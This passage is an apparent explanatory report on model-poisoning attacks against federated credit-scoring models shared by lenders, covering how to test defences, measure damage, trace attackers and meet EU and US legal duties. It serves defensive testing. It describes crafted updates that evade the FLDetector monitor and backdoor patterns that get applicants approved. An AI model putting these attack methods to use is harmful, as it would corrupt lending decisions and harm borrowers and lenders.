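7. Compare the worst results with the pass marks.

### A published test on financial data

In *Financial Data Analysis with Robust Federated Logistic Regression*, Yang, Krishnan and Kulkarni (2025) ran a test of this kind on four public datasets, comparing the plain average, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean. The table shows the AUC without an attack, first for a logistic regression trained on all the data in one place, then for federated training with 100 participants.

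| Dataset | Records | What the model predicts | One place | Federated, similar data | Federated, unequal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankMarketing | 45,211 | Whether a customer opens a term deposit | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| LoanPred | 252,000 | Default on a consumer loan | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| CreditScore | 100,000 | Poor, standard or good credit score | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| CreditRisk | 887,379 | Six loan states, such as current, fully paid or charged off | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 or 0.88 |

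Without an attack, the three rules had the same AUC to two decimal places, except on CreditRisk with unequal data, where the median reached 0.88 and the other two 0.87.

Hostile participants then sent what Yang and colleagues call "wrong or fake local parameters". In one series of experiments, the hostile share of the 100 participants rose from zero to 20%. In two others, the share stayed at 10% while the researchers varied either the number of participants, from 10 to 200, or the number of records per participant, from 25 to 200. They ran each experiment ten times. The plain average had the lowest AUC and got worse as the hostile share grew, and the researchers conclude that it "fails completely". The median and the trimmed mean lost little, and the median did better than the trimmed mean on every dataset. Yang and colleagues chart the AUCs under attack but do not give the values in the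 text.

They don't explain how they made the false parameters, and they leave more sophisticated attacks to later work. Their results therefore support using robust rules against gross errors, but not against crafted updates that resemble honest ones. Patil and others' 2024 paper on relabelled loans, as Zeng and colleagues describe it, doesn't show whether the rules work against such updates either.

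LoanPred is the only one of the four datasets on which the model predicts default as a lender would, but damage from poisoning would be hard to see there because the model's AUC is 0.53, only 0.03 better than guessing. The same records allow much better predictions, since a decision tree reached 0.85 and a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the outcomes of similar borrowers, reached 0.87. Lenders who want to test a logistic regression need data on which it works well, or must first prepare the features so that it does.

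The way Yang and colleagues divided the data also limits what lenders can learn from their test. In the unequal version of the attack experiments, each participant typically had 100 records from one class and 10 from each of the others. For LoanPred, half the lenders therefore had a default rate of 91% and the other half 9%.

Yang and colleagues' advice on the trimmed mean also needs correcting. They recommend cutting a share of values at each end that is at least half the share of hostile participants, but each cut has to match the full share. They attribute the median's advantage over the trimmed mean to a few large honest values that survive the trimming, but cutting too little would also give the median an advantage.

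### Building a realistic copy

Khan and colleagues found six common errors in how researchers test defences. Three concern the simulated federation: data that are too easy to learn, participants that are too similar, and an outdated training method.

In a review of 50 papers, about 30% relied on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. When 20% of participants used Fang and colleagues' optimised attack against a trimmed mean, accuracy on MNIST fell by two percentage points or less. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the drop reached 50%. A defence tested only on MNIST would therefore look far more effective than it is.

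About half of the papers gave all participants similar data. The optimised attack cut the trimmed mean's accuracy on pictures of clothing from 88% to 80% when participants' data differed moderately, and from 86% to 59% when they differed strongly. The stronger differences therefore did little harm by themselves but made the attack much more damaging. Soubih, Lahmer and colleagues found the same pattern in medical images in *Towards Robust Federated Learning*.

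For lending, the split should therefore reflect how real lenders differ. *FSL-BDP* (2026), a study of federated credit-risk models, notes that borrower populations and patterns of default vary substantially across institutions and regions. If the testers assign loans to lenders at random, every lender gets the same mix of borrowers. If they vary only the default rates across lenders, the lenders' models will differ mainly in their intercepts. Dividing loans by region, purpose or occupation is better, because the lenders then also differ in which features predict default.

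For example, the larger consumer dataset in the Imperial College study has 307,511 loans. If the testers keep a fifth for testing, about 246,000 remain for training. One of the splits that Zhang and colleagues used gives 60% to one lender and 4% or 5% to each of nine others, so the smallest lenders have about 9,800 loans each. Such a lender has about 390 defaults if its default rate is 4%, and about 1,570 if the rate is 16%. The testers should include small lenders with each default rate, and at least one lender with borrowers that no other lender serves.

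The lenders also need to leave out loans that are too recent to have defaulted. Otherwise a loan granted last month counts as repaid, and the fastest-growing lender looks the safest. Testing the model on loans newer than its training data shows whether it still works as the economy changes. The lenders need to know this before they can blame an attacker for a fall in performance.

The number of training rounds should match the live system, because a test with too many rounds exaggerates the danger and one with too few understates it. About 40% of the papers used a slow method in which participants send a single training step per round. Khan and colleagues compare an earlier experiment, which ran this method on MNIST for 2,000 rounds, with their own, which used federated averaging and needed only 50. The optimised attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81% in the earlier experiment and from 98%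 to 96% in theirs.

Khan and colleagues also criticise papers for testing only small federations, because attacks become weaker when a server chooses a few phones from hundreds of thousands. Testing larger federations doesn't help lenders, because a defence that works for 100,000 phones may have too few updates to compare when there are ten lenders.

### Measuring what each lender would lose

Comparing the poisoned model with an unpoisoned global model shows how much damage the attack does, and comparing it with the lenders' own models shows whether federated training is still worthwhile. An attack can do damage and still leave federated training worthwhile. In Zhang and colleagues' 60% split, small lenders' own neural networks had an average AUC of 0.700, against 0.756 for the federated network. With ten equal lenders, the average was 0.727 for their own networks and the federated network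 scored 0.752. An attack that lowered the federated AUC by 0.03 would still leave the small lenders in the 60% split better off than on their own, but the ten equal lenders would be slightly worse off on average.

The large lender in the 60% split had an AUC of 0.756 with or without federated training, so any drop in AUC would give it a reason to leave.

The testers should measure the model's performance for each lender separately, which only 4% of the papers in Khan and colleagues' review did. In one of their experiments, which used handwriting from 300 people as the participants' data, an attack on the trimmed mean lowered the global model's accuracy from 82% to 66%, and most individual participants ended up below 66%.

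### Running the attacks

A crude attack, such as reversing an honest update and enlarging it, tests whether the defence works at all. The attack must be strong enough to damage an unprotected model, because otherwise an undamaged model is not evidence that the defence worked.

An experiment by Nayak (2024), in *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation*, shows how easily this can go wrong. He simulated 20 organisations with artificial data meant to resemble fraud detection and clinical risk scoring. Each hostile participant reversed its update and doubled it. If honest updates are alike and a share f of the participants is hostile, the plain average becomes

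(1 − f) − 2f = 1 − 3f

times the honest step. With f = 20%, the model still moves in the right direction at 40% of its normal speed. The attack stops training only when a third of the participants are hostile, and beyond that it reverses training. This fits Nayak's results, in which the plain average stayed close to its unattacked accuracy below about 20% and fell to 32% accuracy when 35% were hostile.

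With one hostile lender among ten, the same attack would slow training by only 30%, so an unprotected federation could pass the test by training for long enough. The hostile lender would have to multiply its reversed update by more than nine to reverse the plain average of the ten updates.

The testers should next run in-range attacks, such as copying the lowest honest value for each coefficient. They should run each attack twice, once with attackers who see every honest update and once with attackers who, like a real lender, know only their own loans and the global models.

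Multi-round attacks should run for the whole training period. Testers can also limit an attack to the last few rounds before deployment, to represent an intruder with brief but well-timed access.

Tests of targeted attacks should at least cover lowering PDs for one segment, raising them for another, and planting a hidden pattern that gets applicants approved. They should also cover an attack on the intercept, because AUC would not detect it.

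The hardest attacks are designed around the federation's own defence. About 40% of the papers in the review used simple attacks instead, such as random noise or reversed updates. To show the difference, Khan and colleagues designed an attack on FLDetector, which compares each participant's update with a prediction based on that participant's past updates. The hostile participant works out the server's prediction and adds a shift about as large as the server's usual prediction error.

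The tests covered four image datasets, four shares of hostile participants from 5% to 20%, and both training methods. At least some attackers escaped detection in 30 of the 32 combinations. With federated averaging, FLDetector caught no attackers in 13 of 16 combinations. With the slower method, it also removed up to 62% of the honest participants.

Testers should count false alarms of this kind in every run. According to Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025), in *KeTS*, model poisoning is particularly dangerous when participants hold different proportions of each class, because their honest updates then differ too. Testers should therefore run the defence with no attacker present and record how often it excludes or scales down each lender. A defence that excludes the farmers' lender in half the rounds is a problem for the federation even if it stops every attack.

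Defence-aware attacks need to come from people who did not design the defence. A small consortium could ask another lender's modelling team or an outside firm to look for weaknesses in the defence. Even a thorough test covers only the attacks the testers thought of, so a pass shows only that those attacks failed.

### How many attackers and how many runs

With ten lenders, the testers should try one, two and three attackers, and should include a test with at least one more attacker than the rule is set to withstand. Exceeding that limit shows whether the rule fails gradually or all at once. In Nayak's test, a trimmed mean that cut 30% of the values at each end lost accuracy slowly, then broke down when the hostile share came close to 30%.

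Soubih and colleagues found that in data poisoning, the number of malicious participants lowered performance more than the share of poisoned records at each one. A broker who sends a few false applications to every lender may therefore do more harm than one who sends many to a single lender, and the test should cover both cases.

The result also depends on which lenders are hostile. There are 10 ways to choose one attacker among ten lenders, 45 ways to choose two and 120 ways to choose three. Testers can run all 175 cases for a scorecard, but for a large neural network they may have to choose a few, including those where the largest lender, the smallest lender or the one with the most unusual borrowers is hostile.

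Each case needs several random seeds because chance can hide an attack that works only sometimes. If an attack succeeds in one run out of five, ten runs have an 89% chance of showing at least one success. If it succeeds in one run out of 20, the chance drops to 40%. Using the same seeds with and without the attack removes much of the random variation from the comparison.

The testers should report the spread between runs as well as the average. Yang and colleagues give each average plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, a range that covers roughly 95% of single runs. The uncertainty of an average over ten runs is only about a third as large, but the wider range is more useful to lenders because they will deploy a single trained model.

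### Ranking, calibration and rare outcomes

AUC is the usual starting point, but it can stay high while accuracy falls sharply. This happened in Yang and colleagues' results without any attacker. On CreditRisk, the median reached an AUC of 0.89 and an accuracy of 88% when participants had similar data. With unequal data, the AUC was still 0.88, but accuracy fell to 34%. The unequal class mixes probably shifted the intercepts, which changed the predicted classes but hardly changed how the model ranked records within each class.

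Accuracy can be just as misleading when one outcome is rare. The table shows Nayak's results with 25% of participants hostile and a class ratio of about 70 to 30. The F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, combines the share of rarer-class cases that the model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Log loss measures errors in the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

| Training | Accuracy | F1 for the rarer class | Log loss |
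|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 0.841 | 0.722 | 0.400 |
| Plain average, attacked | 0.677 | 0.030 | 1.578 |
| Plain average with privacy noise, attacked | 0.663 | 0.024 | 1.571 |
| Trimmed mean, attacked | 0.767 | 0.393 | 0.495 |
| Trimmed mean with privacy noise, attacked | 0.651 | 0.119 | 1.028 |

An accuracy of 0.677 is below the 0.70 or so that a model would reach by always predicting the common class. Log loss shows the damage more clearly. An untrained model that gave every record a probability of 30% would have a log loss of 0.61. Three of the four attacked models did worse, including the one that combined the trimmed mean with privacy noise. The test therefore needs to include such noise if the lender's live system adds it.

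Khan and colleagues found a similar effect in photographs, after making one class ten times as common as each of the other nine. An attack cut overall accuracy by less than a third, from 68% to 48%, but cut the average of the ten classes' accuracies by almost half, from 52% to 27%. The common class, which in a loan book would be borrowers who repay, suffered least, so overall accuracy understated the damage to the other classes.

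Calibration, the agreement between PDs and actual default rates, deserves as much attention as AUC. The simplest check compares the sum of the PDs in a group of loans with the number of defaults. Suppose 1,000 borrowers each have a PD of 8%, so the model predicts 80 defaults. If an attack raises the intercept by 0.5, each PD becomes about 12.5% and the model predicts 125. Chance would typically move the actual number of defaults by about nine, so the gap of 45 stands out.

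Chen, Estrada and Guan (2026) measure expected calibration error in *Bank Credit Default Risk Assessment Model Based on Federated Learning*. To calculate it, they group borrowers by predicted probability of default, take the gap between the average prediction and the actual default rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. On bank data with a default rate of 8.2%, their vertical federated model had an AUC of 0.804 and a calibration error of 0.024. This average gap of 2.4 percentage points is large relative to the default rate.

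An average over all borrowers can also hide a targeted attack. If PDs are 15 percentage points too low for 2% of borrowers, the average gap between predicted and actual default rates grows by at most 0.3 percentage points. Testers should therefore compare the two rates within each segment.

Testers first have to undo any changes the lenders made to the mix of repaid and defaulted loans in their training data. If a training set has 14 repaid loans for every default and a lender repeats the defaults until the two are equal, the model learns odds of default that are 14 times too high, so it gives a borrower with a true PD of 5% a PD of about 42%. Subtracting the natural logarithm of 14, about 2.64, from the intercept corrects this. Without the correction, the honest model would look as badly poisoned as the attacked one.

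### Approvals and losses in money

A change in PD harms someone only if it changes a decision, a price or a reserve against losses. The testers should apply the lenders' real cutoffs to the test loans and record each segment's approval rate under the poisoned and unpoisoned models.

They can then convert the errors into money. The expected loss on a loan is

expected loss = PD × share lost on default × amount owed

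Suppose a borrower owes €10,000 and the lender loses 45% of that if she defaults. In the earlier example of a poisoned plain average, one crafted update changed a borrower's PD from 23.1% to 8.3%. Using unrounded PDs, her expected loss is €1,042 under the honest model and €374 under the poisoned one. A lender that earns €600 on the loan before losses would therefore expect to make €226 but would lose €442 on average.

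Testers can't measure this damage with the poisoned model's PDs, because those PDs make the bad loans look safe. With 100 such borrowers, the poisoned model forecasts losses of about €37,000, while the honest model forecasts about €104,000. A lender that relied on the poisoned model's forecast would set aside too little. Testers should use actual outcomes if the segment is large enough, and otherwise the unpoisoned model's PDs.

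In this example, the lender loses €4,500 on each approved borrower who defaults and €600 in income on each good borrower it refuses, so one bad approval is as expensive as 7.5 wrongful refusals. A test that only counted wrong decisions would treat the two errors as equal. Wrongful refusals also harm applicants in ways that don't appear in the lender's accounts, so the testers should also report refusals of borrowers who went on to repay, by segment.

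Lenders know repayment outcomes only for the loans they granted. If a poisoned model would approve many applicants whom the original lenders refused, a test on past loans will understate the losses.

To measure a backdoor, the testers can use the pattern from their own simulated attack. They take applications that the model refuses, change only the fields in the pattern, and count how many the model now approves. They should do the same with the unpoisoned model, since a smaller loan or a shorter term can be a good reason to approve someone.

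### How small a shift the test can detect

Suppose a segment has 200 applicants and the model approves 20% of them. The approval rate has a standard error of

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 200) ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points. Another 200 applicants from the same segment could easily produce a rate of 17% or 23% without any attack. If the lenders know that the normal rate is 20%, a sample has to differ from it by about 5.5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. For the test to catch an attack four times out of five, the attack has to shift the true rate by about 8 points. If the lenders compare two separate samples of 200, such as two quarters' applicants, these figures rise to about 8 and 11 points.

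The standard error falls slowly as segments grow. It is almost nine points with 20 applicants, and the lenders would need 1,600 to bring it down to one point.

A test on a simulated copy can detect smaller shifts because the honest and poisoned models score the same applicants. Suppose that, among the 200 applicants, the poisoned model approves ten whom the honest model refused and makes the same decision on everyone else. The approval rate rises by 5 points, with a standard error of only about 1.5 points. The DeLong test, which Chen and colleagues use in their bank study, makes the same kind of paired comparison between two AUCs measured on the same loans.

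Checking many segments also produces more false alarms. If the testers check 40 segments and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, they should expect two false alarms when there is no attack. Chen and colleagues apply Holm's correction, which sorts the results by p-value, smallest first. With 40 segments, the first p-value must be no higher than 5%/40, or 0.125%, the second no higher than 5%/39, and so on until one fails. In a segment of 200 applicants with a known normal rate of 20%, the rate must shift by about 9 points to meet the first limit, compared with 5.5 points without the correction.

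The lenders should therefore choose a limited number of segments before the test, starting with those an attacker could profit from most. These are segments defined by details that applicants can choose freely, by products that only some lenders sell, or by groups that only one lender serves.

### Fixing the pass marks

The lenders should agree on the pass marks after they have trained the unpoisoned models but before they run an attack, because people who have seen an attack's results can nearly always find a reason to call them acceptable. The table gives illustrative pass marks for ten lenders, but each federation has to set its own according to what its members can afford to lose.

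| Measure | Example of a pass mark |
|---|---|
| AUC for each lender | At most 0.01 below the unpoisoned global model, and no lower than the lender's own model |
| Calibration in each segment | Predicted defaults within 10% of the unpoisoned model's prediction |
| Approvals in each segment | At most 5 percentage points above or below the unpoisoned model |
| Income minus losses for each lender | At most 2% below the unpoisoned model |
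| Hidden pattern | At most 2 more approvals per 100 refused applications than in the unpoisoned model |
| False alarms | No honest lender excluded in more than 10% of rounds when nobody attacks |

The second row compares two predictions instead of a prediction with actual defaults. In a segment with only 16 expected defaults, chance alone would often produce a gap of more than 10% between predicted and actual defaults, even for an unpoisoned model.

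The federation should pass only if it withstands every attack in its threat model, whatever its average result. If a defence maintains the AUC under nine attacks but the tenth gets a fraud ring's loans approved, the attacker will choose the tenth. The lenders may allow occasional failures among the random seeds, but they should set the limit before testing and examine each failure closely.

Tests with more hostile lenders than the plan allows for don't need a pass mark. Lenders can use them to judge how much warning they would have before the damage became severe. If approvals shift by 6 points with two attackers and by 60 with three, lenders would need to respond urgently to a merger that put a third lender under the same control as two others.

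The testers will probably adjust the defence after the first results, for example by lowering a cap or trimming more values. Each adjustment fits the defence more closely to the attacks they have already run, so they should hold back at least one attack and one way of dividing the loans for a final test, which they run once, after the last adjustment. If the federation fails that test, they need new attacks for the next one.

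A pass applies only to the federation that the lenders simulated. They should repeat the test when a lender joins or leaves, when two members merge, or when they change the features, the aggregation rule or the number of rounds. Once the simulated copy exists, repeating the test for a scorecard takes little more than computing time.

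## Responding to a suspected poisoning and meeting legal duties

Lenders should agree on how to respond to a suspected poisoning before they deploy the shared model. If the model is poisoned, they will keep making bad decisions until somebody notices, and a lender already under suspicion has a strong reason to dispute the procedure.

### The signs, and why defaults arrive late

Any of these signs should start an investigation:

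- A coefficient drifts over several training runs, and neither the economy nor the mix of borrowers explains it.
- Borrowers in one segment default more often than their PDs predicted.
- One lender's updates pull a coefficient in the same direction round after round.

Excess defaults are the most direct evidence of damage, but they come late. The first payment is usually due a month after the loan starts. If the lender records a default after 90 days of arrears, even a borrower who never pays is recorded as defaulting only about four months into the loan.

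In the taxi example, the attack lowered a business owner's PD from 23% to 3.9%. Suppose the lenders grant 15 such loans at the start of each month, and defaults spread evenly over the fourth to twelfth months of each loan. By the end of the seventh month, the lenders have seen about four defaults, while the poisoned model predicted 0.65. If the model were right, four or more defaults would occur only about once in 230 cases. But by then the lenders have granted 105 of these loans, and about 24 of them will default within a year of being granted.

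Missed first payments give an earlier warning. Lenders can also score each application with their own local model, which reveals a gap between 3.9% and 23% on the day of the application. This comparison can also expose wrongful refusals, which never produce a default. It is of little use to a lender whose records contain no taxi businesses.

### Freezing the model and falling back

When a lender reports a suspected poisoning, the server should stop training, release no new global model and preserve its records. The lenders then need another way to decide on applications.

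A lender's own model is the safest substitute because it was trained without other lenders' updates. It may also be much weaker, as the small lenders' own networks were in the Imperial College study. An earlier global model may rank borrowers better, but it could already be poisoned. If the evidence points to one segment, lenders can send applications from that segment to loan officers and use the substitute model for the rest.

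US supervisors accept that a bank may have an urgent business need to use a model before validation is complete. In that case, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends controls such as limits on the model's use or closer monitoring. Lenders can avoid the problem by validating their fallback models in advance.

### Finding the source

Investigators should first rule out ordinary causes, such as a new software release, a changed definition of default or a lender that has started reporting income in thousands.

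Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, start from one wrong decision and work backwards. Their method, FLForensics, uses global models and local updates that the server stored in selected rounds. It gives each participant i an influence score:

sᵢ = −Σₜ αₜ ∇ℓ(x, y; w(t)) · gᵢ(t)

Here x is the misjudged case, y is the outcome the attacker wanted, and ℓ is the model's error measured against y. The gradient of that error is ∇ℓ, the participant's update is gᵢ(t), and the server's step size is αₜ. A high score means the participant's updates moved the model towards the wrong answer.

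When the model is a logistic regression and the attacker wants a borrower to pass as good, each round adds to a lender's score the step size αₜ times the borrower's PD times the amount by which the lender's update would lower her z. For example, if the update lowers the taxi coefficient by 0.15 when the borrower's PD is 23% and the step size is 1, the round adds about 0.035.

Honest participants with many records of outcome y can also have high scores. FLForensics therefore computes a second score from a random input with the same outcome, on which these honest participants also score high. The server groups participants by their two scores and flags as attackers those that score high on the misjudged case but comparatively low on the random input. Jia and colleagues report accurate tracing on five datasets, including against attacks adapted to the method.

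The comparison is less helpful in lending, because most loans at nearly every lender are repaid and lenders differ more in the segments they serve. Suppose only one lender has taxi borrowers, and they do repay. Its honest updates lower the taxi coefficient and little else, so its scores resemble an attacker's. A single default is also weak evidence of an error, since about one in 26 borrowers will default even when their PD of 3.9% is correct. Investigators should therefore add up the scores over all the suspicious loans.

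An accused lender can defend itself by having an auditor repeat its training. The auditor takes the lender's records, the random seeds and the global model from the disputed round, runs the agreed software and compares the result with the update the server received. If the lender trained as agreed, the two should match apart from rounding. The lender must have fixed its records before the round, for example by sending the server a cryptographic fingerprint of them, or it could later invent loans to fit a crafted update. A match doesn't rule out data poisoning, so the auditor should also check a sample of loans against bank statements. An honest lender with unusual borrowers, such as farmers, would pass both checks even if its updates differed greatly from other lenders' updates.

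### Comparing the repairs

Returning to a saved model is the fastest repair. However, *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) points out that the server doesn't know in which round the attack began, so it may not know which saved model is clean. Computer logs may show when an intruder broke in. But if a dishonest lender attacked from the first round, every saved model is poisoned.

Lenders can instead retrain from the beginning without the suspect, at the cost of repeating every round. FedRecover reduces this cost by having the server estimate most of the updates that the remaining participants would send:

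estimated gₖ(t) = stored gₖ(t) + Hₖ · (recovered w(t) − stored w(t))

The matrix Hₖ serves the same purpose as H in FLDetector, except that the server estimates a separate one for each participant. In the wide twelve-lender example, the attack held the coefficient at 1.13, where the average honest update was 0.067. If the recovered coefficient has reached 1.50 and H is −0.1, the estimated update is 0.067 − 0.1 × 0.37 = 0.03. This is correct because it is a tenth of the remaining gap to the best value, 1.80. Replaying the stored 0.067 in every round would push the coefficient past 1.80.

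Estimation errors can build up, so the participants still compute real updates in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that, and in the last five rounds. The server also requests a real update whenever an estimate is unusually large.

Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover on handwritten digits, clothing pictures, shopping records and phone-sensor data. In one test on digits, 40 of 100 participants planted a backdoor that worked every time when the server combined updates with a trimmed mean. The table compares the repairs.

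| Repair | What the server needs | Rounds the participants repeat | Result on handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier saved model | A model from before the attack | None | Not tested |
| Retraining without the attackers | The attackers' identities | All | 7% error; backdoor works in 1% of cases |
| FedRecover | The same, plus stored models and updates | About 12% | 7% error; backdoor works in 1% of cases |
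| Replaying stored updates unchanged | The same as FedRecover | None | Close to random guessing |
| Further training on clean data | About 1,000 clean records with the right mix | None | Comparable to FedRecover; worse if the mix differs |

FedRecover usually matched full retraining even when the detector missed some attackers or flagged honest participants. The main exception was when updates were combined by plain averaging and the detector missed 40% or more of the attackers. These results understate the harm of wrongly flagging a lender, because the other participants in the experiments held similar kinds of data. If the only lender to farmers is wrongly excluded, no repair can recover what the model would have learned from that lender's loans.

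FedRecover also saves less in a short training run. It needs at least 222 rounds of real updates in a 2,000-round run, a saving of about 89%, but at least 27 in a 50-round run, a saving of only 46%. Full retraining is therefore better for most scorecards, since it takes little computing time and adds no estimation error.

Later methods, known as federated unlearning, try to remove a participant's influence without repeating all the training. *FedUP* (2025) averages the remaining participants' models, sets selected weights to zero and then runs a few more rounds with those participants. In a scorecard, setting a weight to zero would temporarily remove a whole feature. Both *FedUP* and *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026) begin after a detector has identified the attackers, so neither method settles a dispute about who they are.

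### Records, and what secure aggregation removes

To trace and repair an attack, the server should keep these records for every round:

- the global model, each local update and its sender;
- the reported loan counts and the weight each lender received;
- the aggregation rule, its settings and the software version;
- fingerprints of each lender's training records and random seeds.

The lenders keep the underlying loans and seeds. For a scorecard with 21 parameters, ten lenders and 50 rounds, the updates take up only 84 kilobytes. Cao and colleagues needed up to 200 gigabytes for their experiments. They acknowledge that stored updates may create a privacy risk if somebody breaks into the server after training. Lenders should therefore encrypt the records and set a deletion date that allows for late defaults. If a lender uses a model for a year and predicts defaults over the following 12 months,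 the last outcomes arrive two years after deployment.

Under ordinary secure aggregation, the server can find the round in which a coefficient began to change, but it can't run FLForensics or FedRecover, which need the individual updates. Each lender could instead store its own updates, send the server a fingerprint of each one, and let an auditor inspect the updates during an investigation.

The lenders could also train ten new models, each leaving out a different lender. This works under secure aggregation because it requires only the sums of the lenders' updates. If the problem disappears only when one lender is left out, investigators should audit that lender. But an attacker that knows about the investigation could train honestly until it ends. Removing an honest lender with unusual borrowers would also change the model.

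### Loans already granted or refused

After the repair, each lender should rescore all applications since the earliest date the attack could have affected decisions. It can then list the borrowers for whom the repaired model gives a different decision, price or loss reserve.

A lender generally can't cancel a loan just because its own model was wrong, although it may have the right to if the borrower lied. It can still contact borrowers before they fall behind, and it can correct its reserves. In the earlier example of a €10,000 loan, the lender would have to reserve another €668.

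The lender should offer a new assessment to applicants it wrongly refused, using current information because their finances may have changed. Borrowers who paid too high a rate may be due a refund, depending on their contracts and local law. In the US, Regulation B requires lenders to keep most consumer applications for 25 months, so the data for this review should exist.

Later training also needs to account for the loan decisions the poisoned model affected. If it refused nearly everyone in a segment, the next dataset will contain almost no repayment outcomes for that segment, and even a model trained without poisoned updates may continue to misestimate those borrowers' risk.

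### Does the EU AI Act cover crafted updates?

Annex III of the EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess the creditworthiness of natural persons as high-risk. This category does not cover models for lending to companies, and it exempts systems that detect financial fraud, like the one Swift tested. It is less clear whether a plain logistic regression counts as an AI system. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, treat models that infer their rules from data as AI, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines place some uses of logistic regression outside the definition.

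According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, providers of high-risk systems must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that include data poisoning and model poisoning. The duty therefore extends to repair. But the wording fits a hostile lender badly in two places:

- The article requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties". A participating lender has permission to send updates and may not be a third party.
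- It describes model poisoning as an attack on "pre-trained components used in training". A local update is a product of the training itself.

Nolte and colleagues read the list of attacks as non-exhaustive, which would bring crafted updates within the article despite the narrow definition. Another argument is that lenders may send only honestly trained updates, so a crafted one is unauthorised. The federation's contract can support this argument by stating that limit.

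Paragraph 4 of the article requires systems to be as resilient as possible to faults, such as a lender's mistake with units. Nolte and colleagues interpret it as covering only unintentional causes. A deliberate attack by an authorised lender could then fall outside both paragraphs, although the general duty in paragraph 1 to achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity would still apply. Lenders are safest assuming that they must defend against crafted updates, but no court has settled the point.

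The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms that these requirements apply to Annex III systems from December 2, 2027. A private lender's system in use before that date is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. Routine retraining probably doesn't qualify, but replacing a scorecard with a neural network might.

Providers must also monitor their systems after release. The law firm Steptoe notes that the Omnibus kept this duty but replaced a planned mandatory template with Commission guidance, due by September 2, 2027.

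### Banking rules in the EU and the US

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to manage technology risks, test their systems and report major incidents to their supervisor. It doesn't cover every non-bank lender. The first report is due within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the bank becomes aware of it. A break-in that produces crafted updates is clearly a security incident. It is harder to classify a case where a dishonest lender sends false numbers through its normal connection, so the federation should decide in advance who will do it.

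In the US, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced their 2011 model-risk guidance on April 17, 2026. They also withdrew the 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports. The new guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't binding, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. But they may act if poor model-risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

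The agencies recommend comparing predictions with outcomes, monitoring models in use and documenting them. These practices would help lenders find and repair a poisoning, although the guidance has no section on attacks. For models from outside suppliers, the Federal Reserve advises banks to understand the design, development data and performance, even when the supplier withholds some details. With a federated model, the details a bank can't inspect include other lenders' records.

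### Who answers for the shared model

Borrowers and supervisors will usually look first to the lender that made the decision. Under the US guidance, each bank is responsible for its own model-risk practices. Under DORA, a bank remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations when it buys technology services, such as running the server, from another company.

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If a credit bureau supplies the global model under its name, the bureau is probably the provider and the lenders are deployers. If ten lenders build the model together without a common company, each may be a provider of the system it puts into service. The Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers, and the Omnibus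 added fines for breaches of this duty. It is unclear whether a lender that sends updates is such a supplier.

The lenders' contract has to specify who compensates whom. It could make a lender pay for all losses from a deliberate attack and for losses from carelessness up to a limit, with a lower limit if the lender reports its own mistake promptly. It should also require every lender to keep its training records and open them to an auditor. Otherwise, a guilty lender could avoid paying by deleting the evidence.

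Some attacks will remain untraced. If ten lenders equally share a €700,000 loss from such an attack, each pays €70,000, including the attacker. A saboteur may accept that cost to harm its rivals, so sharing losses compensates victims but does little to deter attacks.

The contract should also protect accused lenders. The federation could suspend a suspect's updates during an audit but let that lender keep using the fallback model. If the audit clears the lender, the others should readmit it, retrain the model with its updates and pay for the audit.
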